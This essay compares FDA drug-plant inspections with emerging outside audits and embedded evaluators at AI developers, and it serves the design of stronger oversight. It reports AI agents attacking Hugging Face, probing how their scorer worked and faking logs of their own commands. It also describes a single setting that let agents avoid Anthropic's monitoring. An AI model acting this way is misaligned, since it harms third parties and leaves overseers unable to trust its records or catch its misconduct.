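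A lawsuit can also open up a developer's records, because a court can order a company to hand them over. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". But the threat of litigation can make developers more secretive. Charnock and colleagues note that a court once made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a security breach, and that developers may hesitate to let evaluators write such reports.

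### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic started in October with a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

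Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. These terms seem to have taken some negotiating, since Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published. Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom to publish. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical risks, needs the company's approval.

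Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators keep resident examiners inside the largest banks (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)). The comparison is fair for daily access, but a bank can't choose its regulator or decide not to renew the arrangement.

The four assessments OpenAI announced in November are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor training.

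METR's assessment is the closest of the four to an inspection of training records. METR will be able to sample saved versions of the model, training transcripts and monitoring records, and will set its own priorities within the run (thezvi). But the assessment covers only one run, so it could not show whether graders had seen the model's reasoning in another. OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed a broader assessment.

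The table compares two of these arrangements with the powers of FDA and the Commission.

| | FDA at an American drug plant | European Commission | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right of entry | Yes, by law | None in the AI Act's articles on models | By agreement | By agreement, for four months |
| Raw records | Yes, including trade secrets, with some exclusions | Documents, the model and its source code, on request | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see, with three exclusions | Selected models and relevant training data; OpenAI can withhold some material |
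| Notice | None required | The request sets a deadline | The team is already on site | Agreed beforehand |
| Standard | CGMP and the company's application | The AI Act | METR's own judgement of the risks | Four claims about whether models subvert control |
| If the company refuses | Its drugs count as adulterated | A fine | No legal penalty | No legal penalty |
| Publication | Verdicts and citations, and some full reports | The Commission must protect trade secrets | METR publishes, subject to narrow redactions | Two reports, subject to redactions |

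The rules for talking to OpenAI's staff may be the most serious weakness. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The assessors also can't read the company's internal messages. Under the rules Apollo works under, insiders like those who reported Able Laboratories could not have reported problems to the assessors without the company finding out.

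Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. That protection is useful, but FDA investigators can write down what an operator tells them. The blogger thezvi adds that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who worked closely on an earlier outside investigation, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately. Justified or not, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious.

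OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Its protocols also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods (OpenAI).

More than 100 researchers and others have signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and have no other significant business with the companies they examine. Some current partners may not meet the second condition. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Goodfire's main audience at OpenAI will be the company's own researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than inspection.

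### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR had already worked inside OpenAI once, when two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated why the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then agreed to two more visits so they could clarify questions and address gaps in their draft report.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used. Three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours, enough to read about 4 percent of the board at ten seconds an entry. So they gave much of the reading to AI agents, at a cost of roughly $400,000, about five times what FDA says it spends on an average foreign inspection. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that these agents' analysis was "often missing key details, wrong,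 overconfident, or really hard to understand" (quoted in Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

The investigators still concluded that one of the agents' main motives had been to understand how the program that scored them worked. They also found that agents had learned to fake the record of their own commands, so in about 7 percent of the transcripts reviewed, the log did not match what the agent had done. Factory staff sometimes falsify records too, but a drug inspector can question them about it.

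About 10 percent of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because the system had reset the agents' workspaces or ended their sessions early, so nobody can be sure what happened in that part. The investigators could not query the model, so they could not test whether it would behave the same way again. Without OpenAI's infrastructure data, they also had no independent record to compare with the transcripts.

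The investigation still revealed more than a statement from OpenAI would have. OpenAI deserves credit for extending it, but the extension was OpenAI's decision. An FDA investigator who finds a forged log can stay until she understands it, and the company can't make her leave without risking its access to the market.

### How much confidence an audit can give

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI assurance levels (AALs), which indicate how much a reader can rely on an audit. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to trust the company.

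| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can still miss | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | The model through its usual interface, and limited private information | Any deliberate concealment | Now |
| AAL-2 | Months | Samples of training logs, records of how the company allocates computing power, and staff in several departments | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
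| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, training data and safety decisions | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering, and full access for several independent teams | Entirely new ways of cheating | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. These estimates are very uncertain.

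They consider METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report one of the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. An auditor who depends on the developer for information in this way can catch a weak argument but would struggle to catch a training run that nobody mentioned.

AAL-2 would be a large improvement for checking the four training claims in the previous section. An auditor with samples of training logs could check whether graders saw the model's reasoning and repeat some of the published evaluations. She might catch a developer that reported only its favourable results. She would probably need AAL-3 to confirm that a developer had paused training, because at that level auditors account for enough of the computing power to rule out large undisclosed runs.

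Brundage and colleagues include short-notice inspections, regular unannounced visits and rewards for whistleblowers only in AAL-4, which they consider infeasible today. FDA's inspections combine features of three levels. They last days or weeks, as at AAL-1, use original records, as at AAL-2, and can be unannounced, as at AAL-4. FDA can make surprise visits without tamper-evident chips or cryptography because the law lets its investigators in.

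AI auditors could therefore probably start making short-notice visits well before the rest of AAL-4 is ready. Charnock and colleagues warn that such visits would burden developers, who may need time to vet people, issue computers and find staff to answer questions, and might even have to interrupt a large training run. Most of this could be done once, in advance, for a standing pool of auditors. For example, a developer could agree in January that any of 20 vetted people might arrive on any day that year.

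As in a drug plant, advance notice of an inspection matters more for internal messages, half-finished analyses and unregistered evaluations than for records that others hold, such as a cloud company's log of chip use.

### Objections to the comparison

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examined whether governments could approve the most advanced models before release, as FDA approves drugs. They saw several problems: the product is hard to define, nobody knows how likely the worst harms are, those harms may spread far beyond the user, and many parties share the work of building and using a model. They thought better testing and experience with other kinds of regulation might overcome some of these problems.

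Their objections are weaker against inspection than against approval. A regulator has to weigh a model's dangers to decide whether it is safe enough to sell, but an inspector checking whether OpenAI paused a training run for two weeks needs the right logs and doesn't have to know how dangerous the model is. Drug companies also divide the work among contractors, so FDA inspects the contractors too. Later proposals have borrowed from inspection, and Charnock and colleagues cite drug manufacturing as one of several industries where on-site checks are already normal.

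Defining the product is also difficult when inspecting an AI developer. A drug plant makes the same tablet for years, while an AI developer has many versions of its models, some for customers and others for internal use only. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor can be right about the best-known model and miss a riskier one that the company uses privately. Like a good drug inspector, she would have to start with a list of everything the company makes, and it would have to be a list the company did not prepare for her.

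**AI developers have no equivalent of CGMP.** FDA investigators judge a plant against binding rules that the agency has refined since the 1960s. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that nobody has settled how to fund them. For training itself, only recommendations exist, such as OpenAI's guidelines.

An inspector does not need such a standard if she only checks whether the developer's own statements are true, as FDA does when it compares a plant with a drug application. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a similar design, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims.

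The weak point in the comparison is that a drug company must file a detailed application before it can sell a drug, while an AI developer can largely choose what to claim. A developer that claims little gives an inspector little to check, and may even look better than a more open competitor. Checking claims would work much better if a law specified which facts about training every large developer must state.

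**The records are electronic.** A company can alter electronic records quickly and on a large scale. Keeping all records on computers may make some inspection visits unnecessary, but not all. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing the system that monitors its AI agents. METR found that anyone could avoid monitoring by changing one setting, which made an agent's activity look as though it came from a different program. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A copy of the system made for remote testers might not have had the same flaw.

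The second point is another argument for write-once storage and for using logs that other companies hold.

**There are perhaps half a dozen leading AI developers,** so regulators could place inspectors in every one, whereas FDA has to ration its inspections. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each power plant. Placing six inspectors at each of six developers would take 36 people, about a sixth the size of FDA's drug inspectorate.

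Permanent inspectors would solve the problem of advance notice but might grow too friendly with the company, as FDA inspectors who repeatedly visited the same medical device plants may have done. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, or having coworkers who aren't based at the company review their findings.

The small number of AI developers also makes it harder to pay auditors without compromising their independence. In other industries, an auditor's independence typically comes into question when one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees. An AI auditor with six equal clients would get about 17 percent from each. Brundage and colleagues therefore want researchers to find ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the companies they audit. Donations are one option, and METR said in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

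**Few people have the expertise.** Many people who understand large-model training work for the developers or own shares in them. FDA can train an investigator in two or three years, but a new AI inspector's knowledge might be out of date by then. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but would let recent employees work on narrow parts of an audit if they disclose their interests. Inspectors will probably also need AI tools to read the records, although the OpenAI investigation showed that those tools require a lot of human checking.

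**AI companies change quickly.** A drug inspection may stay informative for a year or two, but Brundage and colleagues expect some findings from AI audits to become misleading within days or weeks. This is a strong objection to relying on one visit to show that a developer's safeguards work. It matters less for claims about a finished training run. If graders saw the model's reasoning in March, an inspector can still confirm that in December, as long as the developer has kept the grader inputs.

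**The secrets are more valuable.** A rival could gain far more from a developer's training methods than from a tablet recipe, and someone who stole a model's weights could run it without safeguards. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Evaluators can reduce this risk by working on the developer's premises and computers, because they then take no data away. Charnock and colleagues add that this kind of training data is sensitive mainly in bulk, so a developer could let evaluators read a random sample at little risk.

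### Where the comparison holds

The best reason to borrow from FDA is that AI developers, like drug companies, hold the original records and publish summaries, which can be accurate and still mislead. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1 percent of its agents' internal activity, but its monitors of the models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations in which the agents attacked Hugging Face. In FDA's terms, the percentage might have had factual integrity, but it lacked contextual integrity, because readers could not tell that the unmonitored share included some of the riskiest work.

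Only someone with access to the list of all evaluations and the monitoring logs could have noticed the gap beforehand. An outsider who tested the finished model would not have found it.

Regulators can also penalize refusal, as FDA does by treating a plant's drugs as adulterated. The Commission's fines are a start, but they apply only to the records and access it thinks to request. Brundage and colleagues suggest that when a company denies access without a good reason, auditors should assume the worst about whatever it is hiding, as financial auditors sometimes do. This would improve on the current agreements, under which evaluators can only report that they were not allowed to look. But an auditor's bad opinion hurts a developer only if customers, investors or governments act on it.
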